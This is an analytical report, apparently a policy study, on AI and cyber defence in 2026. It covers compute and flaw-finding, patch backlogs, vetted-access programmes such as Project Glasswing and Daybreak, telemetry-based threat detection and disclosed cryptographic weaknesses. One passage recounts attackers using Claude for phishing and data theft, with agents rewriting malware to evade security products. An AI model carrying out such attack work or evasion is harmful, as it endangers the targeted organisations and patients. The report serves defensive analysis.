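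Bitcoin uses "proof of work", in which computers compete to solve a meaningless puzzle and each one's chance of winning depends on how much computing it does. In Breunig's words, "You don't get points for being clever." If security works like this, the organisations with the most inference compute will be the best protectors, and a hospital can never match them.

Breunig's own conclusions point less towards centralisation. Companies that rely on the same open-source library can all spend tokens on securing it, and together they may well outspend any one firm that writes its own version. A popular library is also a more valuable target, so attackers will spend more on it. Breunig expects developers to add a third stage, hardening, after writing and reviewing code. In that stage a model searches for exploits until the budget runs out, and the market value of an exploit determines how large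 the budget needs to be.

Measurements support part of this. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI ran seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on The Last Ones and on a seven-step attack against an industrial control system. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget for a run raised the success rate by about the same amount, with no plateau observed. Spending more money therefore helps, but each extra dollar adds less. If a doubling added five percentage points, spending ten times as much would add about 17.

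The programmer who writes as antirez rejects the proof-of-work analogy. Enough work always solves a proof-of-work puzzle, but a model that examines the same code repeatedly eventually runs out of new paths to explore, and is then limited by its intelligence. As an example, antirez uses a flaw in how the operating system OpenBSD handles SACK, a feature that lets computers confirm which pieces of data have arrived. To find the flaw, a model has to connect a missing check, an integer overflow and a branch of code that should never run in that situation. In antirez's trials, weak models sometimes flagged the missing check or the overflow, but didn't understand how the two combine. From this, antirez concludes that better models, and earlier access to them, will matter more than the number of processors.

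That is an informal test of one flaw, but broader evidence points the same way. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that the benefit of extra inference compute eventually levels off, and that models with more training compute score higher at any inference budget. A developer who cuts training compute to a tenth needs roughly 25 times as much inference compute to make up for it, and even more on long, hard tasks. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success cost only about $50, according to KBY Technologies, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Sol seems to have been limited more by its ability than by the number of tokens it could use.

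Garfinkel and Dafoe's model shows another problem with Breunig's rule. If a program has 100 flaws and the defender puts in 50 units of effort against the attacker's two, the defender has made 25 times the attacker's effort but should still expect to leave the attacker one zero-day. Protection comes from finding nearly all the flaws. A program that its makers stop changing has a finite number of them, whereas a proof-of-work puzzle has no comparable end point.

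Spending probably decides some contests, such as those over the huge, constantly changing programs that everyone uses. It seems less important for a single hospital, because searching has become so cheap. Breunig's $12,500 is the price of an entire token budget, so it is not strictly comparable with the $168 that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed on Zero Energy, but the later figure is for a much harder network. An attacker and a hospital can both easily afford $168, so what the hospital does with the results matters more than how much it spends on the search.

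### The patching bottleneck

A year ago Microsoft was fixing about 100 vulnerabilities a month. It fixed more than 1,400 in October 2026 and almost 1,100 in November, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026). Sixty-three of the November flaws were critical, meaning that an attacker could take over a Windows machine with little or no help from its user. Microsoft says AI helped it find and fix so many. British officials had predicted this wave of patches, which the NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026) traces to "decades of technical debt", the upkeep that software makers and their customers had put off.

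Microsoft and the Linux kernel project have many paid engineers and have so far released fixes at a record rate. A volunteer who maintains a small library at weekends may not be able to do the same. Counts of released fixes also leave out the reports that no one has read yet, and people who use AI to search for flaws can add to that backlog at very little cost to themselves.

Organisations that use the software face the larger problem. After Microsoft disclosed the Outlook flaw, which attackers were already exploiting, CISA gave US federal agencies almost three weeks to patch it. KBY Technologies reports that on 1 December the NCSC asked for internet-facing systems to be patched "within hours (rather than days)". Few hospitals can patch that quickly, because they have to schedule updates around machines that staff use day and night.

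Finding a flaw does not lead to a fix when the manufacturer no longer repairs the system. Martin reports that the NCSC's Richard Horne complained in November that organisations keep such end-of-life systems running to save money. If ten of the hospital's 100 flaws are in such equipment and the hospital fixes 99% of the rest, the attacker's chance of having a way in rises from 5% to 43% in the worked example. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC advises organisations to replace or remove any internet-facing system that nobody can scan, patch or monitor, and to assume until then that it may already be compromised. A strong model might help to find such machines, but the hospital still has to pay for new ones.

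*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes a related point about organisations that lag behind in security. Garfinkel and Dafoe's hopeful result, that defenders benefit when both sides invest heavily, assumes that companies do invest. If attackers spend more and a company spends nothing, the attackers gain.

### Chismon's argument

The fullest argument that defenders will struggle to use AI is *One does not simply defend agentically*, a September 2026 NCSC blog post by Dave Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture. It opens by citing the security researcher Halvar Flake, who holds that attackers face technical problems while defenders face political ones.

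Attackers can automatically check whether an attack has succeeded, because the exploit works or the malware reports back. Automated tools do well with such clear signals. Defensive work often has no equivalent, since a quiet network may be secure or may contain an undetected intruder. Martin, summarising the post, also explains that a failed attack usually does the attacker little harm, whereas defenders act on live systems. A bad patch can cut off remote access for all staff, and a bad firewall rule can stop part of the business from working. Chismon concludes that a human has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it, which slows defenders down.

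*Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers* (Heaton, 2026) lists everyday obstacles to improving security: getting the money to replace an ageing server, agreeing a time for patching, and winning approval for a firewall change when nobody is sure what it will break. No AI product resolves these problems or changes the fact that security is one of an organisation's many expenses, while breaking in is the attacker's whole job.

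AISI's experiments support the point about signals. The Decoder reports that extra compute helped most where a model could check its own work, such as by testing an exploit, and did very little where feedback was late or missing. If the same holds in real networks, more compute will improve an attacking agent more than an agent that watches for intruders.

Chismon's post suggests that defenders start with low-risk uses of AI, such as summarising threat reports for human analysts. It also offers a framework for deciding which actions to automate, based on their reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. By those measures, a hospital might let an AI agent isolate one office laptop, which a technician can reconnect in a minute, but not change the firewall in front of the intensive care unit. In Chismon's view, making the riskier actions safe enough to automate is an unsolved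 research problem, and organisations should improve their security in ordinary ways without waiting for a solution.

Six weeks later the NCSC was more hopeful in its annual review. It predicted that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", though it added that this "is not a given". Defenders own the network and can put sensors in it, change it and decide what counts as normal behaviour on it. The two positions are compatible if the NCSC is describing what defenders could do with enough money and discipline, and Chismon is describing what most of them can do now. The autumn's attacks fit Chismon's diagnosis better, because they exploited weaknesses that defenders already knew how to fix.

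### AI also writes and tests patches

AI speeds up repair as well as discovery. A model that finds a flaw can write a fix, rerun the exploit to check that it now fails, and run the program's existing tests to see whether anything else has broken. This kind of defensive work has a clear success signal, so Chismon's argument applies to it much less. Horne says AI is helping people find and fix vulnerabilities "faster than ever", and Microsoft could hardly have released ten times its usual number of patches without that help. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which presents joint work with the NCSC, lists hardening systems and improving detection among the tasks AI could speed up.

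Microsoft's record gives the reply some support. KBY Technologies' *Patch Tuesday 2026* (2026) counts 5,552 Microsoft flaws up to the end of November, 4.7 times as many as in 2025. Microsoft marked 21 of them as exploited, compared with 23 the year before. If attackers had been finding unknown flaws as fast as Microsoft, the number marked as exploited should have risen too. But the mark normally records whether attacks had begun when the patch came out, so it can miss attacks on customers who were slow to install the patch, which are the attacks to expect if patching is the bottleneck.

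AI seems to be easing the shortage of patches more than the shortage of people and time to install them. Automated tests can show that a patch works on the maker's machines, but not that it will work with a hospital's fifteen-year-old scanner software. Installation is easiest where the supplier runs the software itself. When a cloud company patches its own email service, every customer gets the fix at once without doing anything. A firm that has a strong model and also runs its customers' systems can turn better searching for flaws into better protection more reliably than a laboratory that only sells access to a model. A hospital that lets such a firm run its systems becomes safer, but would find it harder to change suppliers.

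### Why biology is different

Defenders can hope to catch up in cyber security because finding a flaw is a large part of removing it, and because the maker can copy one fix to every machine. Other fields lack these features. Garfinkel and Dafoe use missile defence as their example of a contest that more spending on both sides does not turn in the defender's favour. If an attacker fires A missiles at a ship, the ship fires D interceptors, each interceptor works with probability P, and each missile that gets through hits with probability Q, the expected number of hits is:

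Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

If the ship fires one interceptor at each missile, P is 80%, and every surviving missile hits, then ten missiles produce two hits on average and 100 missiles produce 20. The ship takes ten times as many hits even though both sides have spent ten times as much. To change this, the defender would have to fire so many interceptors that they would get in each other's way.

Biology may be harder still for the defender. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts how proteins behave. Even a very capable one may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a somewhat weaker model. After identifying the agent, the defender still needs a treatment, which may not exist, and then has to test, manufacture and deliver it to patients in time. In terms of the worked example, *d* could stay low however good the defender's model is.

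The evidence here is limited. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a single study, which suggests that biology currently favours offence and that AI may increase this advantage. The report also warns that work on defensive AI can speed up the development of offensive capabilities. Some defences, such as masks and better ventilation, do not depend on having the best model.

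If the study is right, a firm with the best biological model could not sell protection from weaker models the way it can sell vulnerability scanning. It could protect people mainly by keeping dangerous capabilities from those who would misuse them, and it would lose that option once another developer published the weights of a model good enough to do harm.

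## Who supplies AI cyber defence, and on what terms?

Besides keeping a dangerous model from those who would misuse it, a leading AI firm can give chosen cyber defenders access to it. Both Anthropic and OpenAI do this. Either company can end a customer's access to its models, but neither can undo a repair that a model has already helped to make. A hospital therefore depends less on these companies if most of its protection consists of finished repairs rather than a service that has to keep running.

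### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic had no safeguards strong enough to stop customers from misusing that skill, so it kept the model off general sale and gave it to about 50 organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists launch partners including Microsoft, Apple, Google, the Linux Foundation and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other members build or maintain critical software.

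The partners were to search their own code and the open-source code they rely on, and fix any flaws before other AI developers had comparable models. Some of the flaws had survived extensive testing, including a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits run out, participants pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*. At the output price, $100 million would cover about 8,000 attempts with the token budget that AISI gave Mythos Preview on The Last Ones.

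In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including some in power, water and healthcare. Each first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. An ordinary hospital was too small to qualify on this measure, though it might use software from a company that did. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access.

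In August Anthropic began to offer the results of Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, to people who could not use the model directly. Someone who receives only a list of proposed patches has much less opportunity to steer a model towards an attack than someone who can type any request into it. Anthropic announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that business customers could have the model scan their own code, and that security companies would build it into their products. Anthropic also set up a $35 million fund for open-source security. The fund pays in Claude credits, so projects get more use of Anthropic's models but no money to hire maintainers.

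### What did the partners find and fix?

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the programme's first update, reports that Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Outsiders cannot check this figure, because Anthropic published totals and examples but not the underlying data. Its reason is that software companies usually keep a new flaw private for about 90 days so that users can update before attackers learn of it. This justified withholding the data at first, but the 90 days ended in August for the flaws counted in May. Since then, it has justified secrecy only about flaws that many users have still not patched.

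Anthropic gave more detail about its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects, which suggests how much such a total might shrink on inspection.

| Stage reached by 22 May | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Of these, checked by security researchers | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real flaws | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
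| Patched | 75 |

Security researchers confirmed the severity of 62% of the flaws they checked. If the 10,000 were all unchecked estimates with the same error rate, about 6,200 would remain. The true number is probably higher, since the partners know their own code. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs and judged the model's false alarm rate to be lower than that of human testers. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox.

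The later figures on repairs are worse. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported at least 129,000 verified flaws by October. In November the security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger of findings in open-source software. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic had made 7,349 public and marked 217 as fixed. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's free scanning service.

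Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, objects that the ledger shows only the open-source part of the programme. It omits any repairs that Microsoft or Cisco quietly makes to its own products. Anthropic also said in May that it probably undercounts fixes, because some maintainers patch without a public notice. VulnCheck's count is therefore poor evidence about the whole programme, but better evidence about volunteer projects, where the shortage of people to write and check patches seems to have used up much of the head start. When it launched a wider "Cyber Mission" in October, Anthropic (2026) conceded that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

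### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI started earlier and has admitted more organisations. It introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme for vetted security professionals, in February 2026. In April it began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. In May it launched Daybreak, which combines vetted access with a code-scanning tool and a network of security companies. IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race* calls Daybreak OpenAI's answer to Mythos. By September, OpenAI had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces.

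That figure comes from *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), in which OpenAI also promises $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for defenders with small budgets, such as water utilities, local governments and community banks. OpenAI is starting in the United States and wants recipients to use the subsidy within six months, or by about March 2027. A utility that builds its security work around Daybreak could then face the full price. OpenAI also has a separate initiative for open-source software, Patch the Planet, in which researchers help maintainers turn findings into fixes. OpenAI reported that more than 30 projects had signed up by June.

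Google is a Glasswing partner, competes with Anthropic in developing frontier models, and sells access to Claude through its cloud. Its own defensive tools include Big Sleep, an agent that searches for unknown flaws, and CodeMender, which writes patches. Google has contributed some of these patches to open-source projects.

### How access works at the end of 2026

A hospital needs no special approval to use Anthropic's public models for ordinary security work, such as reviewing its code, patching known flaws and sorting through alerts. The company's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that these models block most other cyber work because defenders and attackers often make the same requests. Since October, organisations that need more access have applied for one of three tiers, and existing Glasswing members move to the highest. OpenAI has two tiers.

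| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to incidents, checking whether a flaw is real | Organisations and individuals |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations, up to 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users |
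| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Code review, malware analysis, incident response | Organisations and individuals |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations |

OpenAI keeps the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, its strongest general model, for members of Blue, the lower tier. Only Red members can use the model for work those safeguards would block. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, requires a further approval.

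**Vetting.** Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) asks individuals for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Organisations supply their registration details and confirm that they have certain security controls. From 15 December, even the lowest tier requires phishing-resistant sign-in. A company's own team of test attackers must also pass background checks and show certificates, public work or a past test report. The US government helps review applications for the highest tier. OpenAI also verifies businesses, and buying its products does not guarantee approval (*Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*).

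Some grounds for refusal have little to do with an applicant's competence. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists an organisation's legal environment and the risk that somebody could compel it to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers.

**Permitted uses.** Members may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and may not pass on their access. A security company that wants to use Claude for clients needs Anthropic's approval for each service. The company's staff can run the model and deliver a finished report, or the company can sell a defensive product whose users cannot direct the model. Anthropic does not yet approve products that let customers prompt the model. OpenAI sends companies that want to offer such products to a separate partner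 programme.

**Monitoring.** Anthropic retains members' data to detect misuse, and by default people review what its automated systems flag. Some organisations have exemptions. The retained data may well include details of a customer's unpatched flaws. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes the arrangement as closer surveillance in exchange for models without their usual filters.

**Withdrawal.** In October Anthropic reserved the right on its page to "review, narrow, or withdraw a grant", without naming conditions. By December it had limited this to activity that breaks its policies, though it still decides "at any time in our sole discretion". The contract terms that OpenAI was using in August are broader and let it suspend or end access without a refund whenever it thinks this necessary for the security of its services or its business. Neither clause requires the company to give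 notice. Access can also end without a dispute. For example, OpenAI will remove an older model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, from its programming interface on 1 February 2027 and has told customers to move to another model.

### Anthropic's pause

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would postpone training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). It also announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the broader reason in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), writing that AI is overtaking people in field after field and that developers need to "slow down enough to navigate it safely".

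The pause does not remove access to any existing model, so it does not weaken a hospital's current defences. Its effect on dependence will be determined by whether Anthropic gives vetted defenders new models during the pause. If it does, as it gave Mythos Preview to the Glasswing partners, members will have models that other customers cannot buy. If nobody outside Anthropic receives the new models, open-weight models will have time to catch up with those already on sale.

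### Fixes that last and services that stop

Most of what the AI firms offer falls between a published patch and a network monitoring service. A hospital can install a published patch without asking anyone, and the patch keeps working after the company that found the flaw is no longer involved, so the supplier gains no continuing hold over the hospital. A service that monitors the hospital's network works only while someone runs it.

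| Service | If the supplier leaves | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Published patch | The repair stays, and others can still install it | Lasting |
| Old code rewritten in a safer programming language | The new code stays | Lasting |
| Training and published methods, such as Cisco's open-source design for a scanning system | Staff can go on using them, though they age | Mostly lasting |
| One-off scan | The findings stay but do not cover later code | Mostly lasting |
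| Regular scanning, such as Claude Security or Anthropic's free service for open-source projects | Earlier repairs stay, but new code goes unchecked | Continuing |
| Access to a restricted model, whether paid for or subsidised | Past results stay, but no new work is possible | Continuing |
| Monitoring and incident response | Protection stops at once | Continuing |

In the earlier worked example, fixing 99 of 100 flaws left the attacker a 5% chance of finding a way in. If regular scanning then stops and programmers add two new flaws a month, that chance rises to 14% after one month, 30% after three months and 72% after a year. The old repairs still help, but the hospital needs a new scanner within weeks.

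The assumed rate of change matters a great deal. A system that nobody alters would stay at 5%, unless attackers got better at searching. A company that writes new code every day would lose its protection sooner. Monitoring, by contrast, gives no protection after it stops.

Glasswing was originally meant to produce lasting repairs in shared software. Many of the additions since August are continuing services, such as regular scans and models running inside security products. These services reach far more defenders than the original programme did, but they also leave those defenders with more to lose if a supplier withdraws.

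### How many suppliers are there?

A hospital shopping for AI defence will find dozens of products. OpenAI's partners alone announced more than 35 in September. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) names partners ranging from consultancies such as Accenture and KPMG to security companies such as Sophos and Fortinet. These products all use OpenAI's models, so a hospital that switches between them may still depend on the same laboratory. Buying through a cloud company does not add a supplier either. AWS, Google and Microsoft all sell Claude, but Anthropic decides who may use it with reduced safeguards.

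However, security companies do more than resell models. They have staff who know their customers' systems, and many sold protection long before these models existed. If CrowdStrike lost access to every frontier model, its software would still run on its customers' computers. *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that ArmorCode, a security company, uses its vetted access to Claude in research and engineering, to examine whether attackers could exploit particular flaws. Losing that access would presumably slow this work but not shut off ArmorCode's product.

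Three large vendors, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, belong to both Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's partner programme. If one laboratory cut them off, they could move work to the other's models, and their customers might hardly notice. But a single event could lead both laboratories to refuse the same customer, because both are American companies and watch for the same kinds of misuse.

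The other substitute for the restricted programmes is an open-weight model, which no supplier can withdraw. A model some months behind the frontier is enough to deal with the familiar weaknesses attackers used this autumn, so the programmes are hard to replace only when a defender needs the newest capabilities.

There is little direct evidence on how hard it is to switch providers, but the application process sets a minimum time. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and on a service for clients in about a week. Red Team Access is supposed to take two weeks but currently takes longer. A two-week gap in scanning would raise the risk in the worked example from 5% to about 10%, an unwelcome but tolerable increase. Changing the company that monitors a network probably takes much longer, because the new company has to install its own sensors and learn what normal activity looks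 like. The hospital's hardest provider to replace is therefore the one that monitors its network, which is usually a security or cloud company rather than the laboratory that trained the model.

### Should access be selective?

Restricted access is meant to give defenders time to fix flaws before attackers get a similar model. If a laboratory releases a strong model to everyone on the same day, an attacker can use a new exploit within hours, while the defender still has to write, test and distribute a patch. In May, Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview at two weeks. GLM-5.3 took about five months to catch up with that model, so a well-staffed software company had time for many rounds of repairs. People outside the programme also benefit, since a hospital that uses Firefox gets Mozilla's fixes without belonging to Glasswing.

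But the hospital gets no help with software that only it uses, such as a booking system written by its own staff, because no partner will search that code. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. About 200 organisations had access at the time, at most one for every thousand that would probably need it.

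Anthropic, a private company, also chose those 200. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. Choosing partners by how many people an attack on them could harm is sensible, but no public authority set that rule, and it favours large firms. An applicant that Anthropic turns down can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic makes that decision too. At the launch, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might be a better long-term home for such work.

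The argument for restriction was strongest in April, when no comparable model was public and Anthropic had no adequate safeguards. It weakens for each capability that an open-weight model comes to match. After September, Claude might still refuse to test an exploit for a defender without approval, while an attacker could download GLM-5.3 and do the same work. The refusals still keep attackers from using a convenient hosted service and any skills that open models lack, but delaying legitimate work adds less safety than it did in the spring.

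Access has also widened. Individuals can now apply, and the lowest tier has no default limit on the number of users. Organisations in countries that Anthropic considers risky and organisations with weak security are the most likely to remain excluded. A small hospital that cannot introduce phishing-resistant sign-in does not qualify, although it may need help more than most applicants. Anthropic has a reason to require this, since an intruder who stole the hospital's login would also gain access to the model. The hospital can instead buy a finished service from an approved security company, but it then has no agreement with the AI firm, which could end the service.

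## Who can see attacks as they develop?

A company that monitors a hospital's network is hard to replace partly because it also monitors thousands of others, so it can recognise an attack on the hospital that it has already seen elsewhere. Most AI laboratories do not receive data from so many customers' networks. They do see misuse of their own models, and they sometimes learn of a weakness before anyone else because an unreleased model found it.

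### From telemetry to a warning

Telemetry is the data that software and networks send back about activity on them. In a hospital, for example, a program on each laptop reports which other programs start and which files they change. The mail system records who sent each message, the cloud service records who signed in and from where, and the firewall records connections to the outside. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) products watch individual devices, while security information and event management (SIEM) systems combine records from the whole organisation (Paulus, 2025, *Europe’s Cybersecurity Depends on the United States*).

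Suppose someone signs in to a nurse's account from abroad at three in the morning. A program that nobody has used before then starts on a ward computer, and the computer sends a large file to an unknown server. Each event could be innocent. A rule may flag the combination, or a machine-learning model may flag it as different from the network's normal activity. An analyst, either a person or an AI agent, decides whether it is an attack. If it is, the monitoring company isolates the computer and records features that would identify the attack elsewhere, such as the server's address or a fingerprint of the malicious file. It can then search other customers' telemetry for those features and block them everywhere.

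Most events are harmless, so even an accurate rule produces many false alarms. If the hospital's systems record ten million events a day and a rule wrongly flags one in 100,000, analysts get 100 false alarms a day. Comparing customers also helps analysts recognize false alarms. A program that has run on 50,000 other networks for a year is probably safe, but one that appeared this morning at three hospitals deserves a closer look.

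### Why scale helps

A simple calculation shows how much the number of customers matters. Suppose an attacker uses the same tool against one randomly chosen organisation after another. A security company protects a share *s* of all possible targets, and it recognises an attack on a customer with probability *p*. The average number of attacks up to and including the first one it recognises is:

1 / (s × p)

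| Share of targets protected | Chance of recognising an attack | Average number of attacks until the first recognition |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 200 |
| 1% | 100% | 100 |
| 2% | 50% | 100 |
| 20% | 50% | 10 |
| 40% | 50% | 5 |

A better AI model raises *p*, and more customers raise *s*. Doubling either has the same effect, but *p* cannot exceed 100%, so a company with 1% of the market can't make up for its small share with a perfect model. A laboratory that receives no telemetry has an *s* of zero and recognises no attacks this way, however much compute it owns. Compute matters once a company has the data, because running a strong model over millions of events is expensive.

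The benefit of size also levels off. Growing from 1% to 2% of the market spares 100 organisations on average, while growing from 20% to 40% spares five. Several large companies can therefore each offer good protection, and a hospital gains little by choosing the largest. But a new company with few customers is at a serious disadvantage.

The companies with the widest view of attacks are mostly established security vendors. According to Paulus, American firms including CrowdStrike, IBM, Recorded Future and Google, through its subsidiary Mandiant, dominate the market for threat intelligence, or information about who is attacking and how. Firms that already collect incident data through their own products for monitoring devices (EDR) and analysing security logs (SIEM) can produce this intelligence more easily, which gives them an advantage in the market. Of the four, only Google is also a leading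 developer of frontier models.

### What AI laboratories see

An AI laboratory sees what people ask its models to do. Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its most detailed case concerns Russian-speaking spies whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-20006 and connects with the hacking group Midnight Blizzard. They used Claude to research targets, build phishing sites, run commands on victims' systems and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations that the spies had targeted or planned to target, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

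A security company usually notices an attack when the attack reaches a customer. Anthropic could see target lists and malware in development, as well as victims who had bought no security products. It says it shared intelligence with authorities and other companies "where appropriate", so it also decides whom to warn.

The case shows that detecting an attack once may not be enough to block it everywhere. The group's AI agents tested its malware against security products and, if any detected it, rewrote it until none did, then prepared the new version for use. A fingerprint of the old file would no longer help the next victim. Defenders can instead look for behaviour that is harder to change, such as an unfamiliar device joining an account and copying the whole mailbox. This requires knowing what normal activity looks like on many networks, which probably makes large collections of telemetry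 more valuable.

Other cases in the report show how quickly a warning must arrive to be useful. Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In another intrusion, the attackers used one stolen developer credential to gain full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and says they are not typical, so they do not show how common such attacks are. In July, Microsoft published a report on a method that GTG-20006 also used, in which attackers hijack hotel Wi-Fi to deliver malware to guests. A company that sees the victims' side can evidently discover some of the same activity, although the publication dates do not show who noticed it first. Laboratories can also mistake an attacker for a legitimate user. One attacker used an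 AI access key stolen from a victim to attack other organisations for about three weeks.

Anthropic can see attacks develop only because requests to Claude pass through its servers. It can't see what attackers do with an open-weight model on their own hardware, which many used in the autumn. If attackers reach a closed model through an illegal reseller, the laboratory still receives the requests but may not know who is behind them. Open models trail the frontier by only months, so attackers can usually use a capable model without being watched.

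Governments also have limited sight of how open-weight models could be misused. The US scheme that lets agencies test some models for up to 30 days before wider release will not include them, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. A cloud company that hosts an open model for an attacker may still notice signs of misuse, and the victim's own telemetry still works. As misuse moves to open models, the laboratories see less of it, while security companies see much the same as before.

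### What Europe receives from the United States

Whole countries can depend on others to see attacks. Paulus, of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP), wrote in November 2025 that Europe gets security products, intelligence and public databases from the United States. In Paulus's view, Europe would therefore remain dependent even if it built its own versions of the American cloud services and office software on which public debate had concentrated.

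| What Europe receives | Main source | What Europe could do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Firewalls, antivirus, EDR and SIEM | US companies such as Microsoft, Cloudflare, IBM and Broadcom | Buy from smaller European vendors or from countries such as Israel and Canada |
| Commercial threat intelligence | US security companies | Favour European vendors in public purchasing, and have companies share incident data with governments |
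| Findings from "hunt forward" operations | US Cyber Command | Run such operations itself |
| Databases of known vulnerabilities | Bodies funded by the US government | Take over the funding |
| Security work on open-source software | US government programmes | Expand European funds |

In a hunt forward operation, an allied government invites American military specialists to search its networks for intruders. Many of these operations have taken place in the Baltic states and south-eastern Europe. The host country learns about any intruders found, and Cyber Command has shared some findings with other allies or published them. American vendors also use the findings to improve their products, so a European hospital that uses those products may benefit without knowing it.

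The EU has its own project for this work, the Cyber Rapid Response Teams, which Lithuania leads and eleven other countries have joined. The project began in 2018 but had carried out only two missions by late 2025, both in Moldova. Funding for open-source security is also modest. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, which Paulus considers an important model, had a budget of €17 million in 2024.

Paulus thinks Washington is more likely to cut funding or turn its attention to China than to deliberately use Europe's dependence against it. A change of priorities could still do harm. In March 2025, newspapers reported that Cyber Command had received orders to stop planning operations against Russia and that CISA had told staff to stop following Russian threats. Both denied the reports. If American agencies did lose interest in Russian hackers, commercial vendors might too, because those agencies are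 among their most important customers.

Replacing the databases and grants would mostly take money, but the security products would be much harder to replace because European vendors have fewer customers and therefore less data. Paulus does not estimate how long this would take, and the study predates the AI models of 2026. But large American vendors also depend on telemetry from European customers. Losing it would lower their *s*, making them slower to recognise attacks that begin in Europe.

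### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Sometimes seeing a new weakness first matters more than seeing an attack. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps data secret and proves who sent it. The hospital relies on it whenever a doctor opens a patient record over the internet or a computer checks that an update came from its maker. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

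The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so organisations have to switch to other algorithms and cannot just correct the code. The companies and the US government recommend post-quantum cryptography, a set of public standards designed to resist future quantum computers. According to the companies, these standards rely on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses.

The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. Britain's NCSC then learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). At least one large technology company, Cloudflare, was also briefed, according to its chief executive, Matthew Prince, who said the matter was serious (Soghoian 2026, *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*). The public learned of the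 discovery on 2 December. Neither the companies nor the agencies have named the affected algorithms, and the companies are also withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

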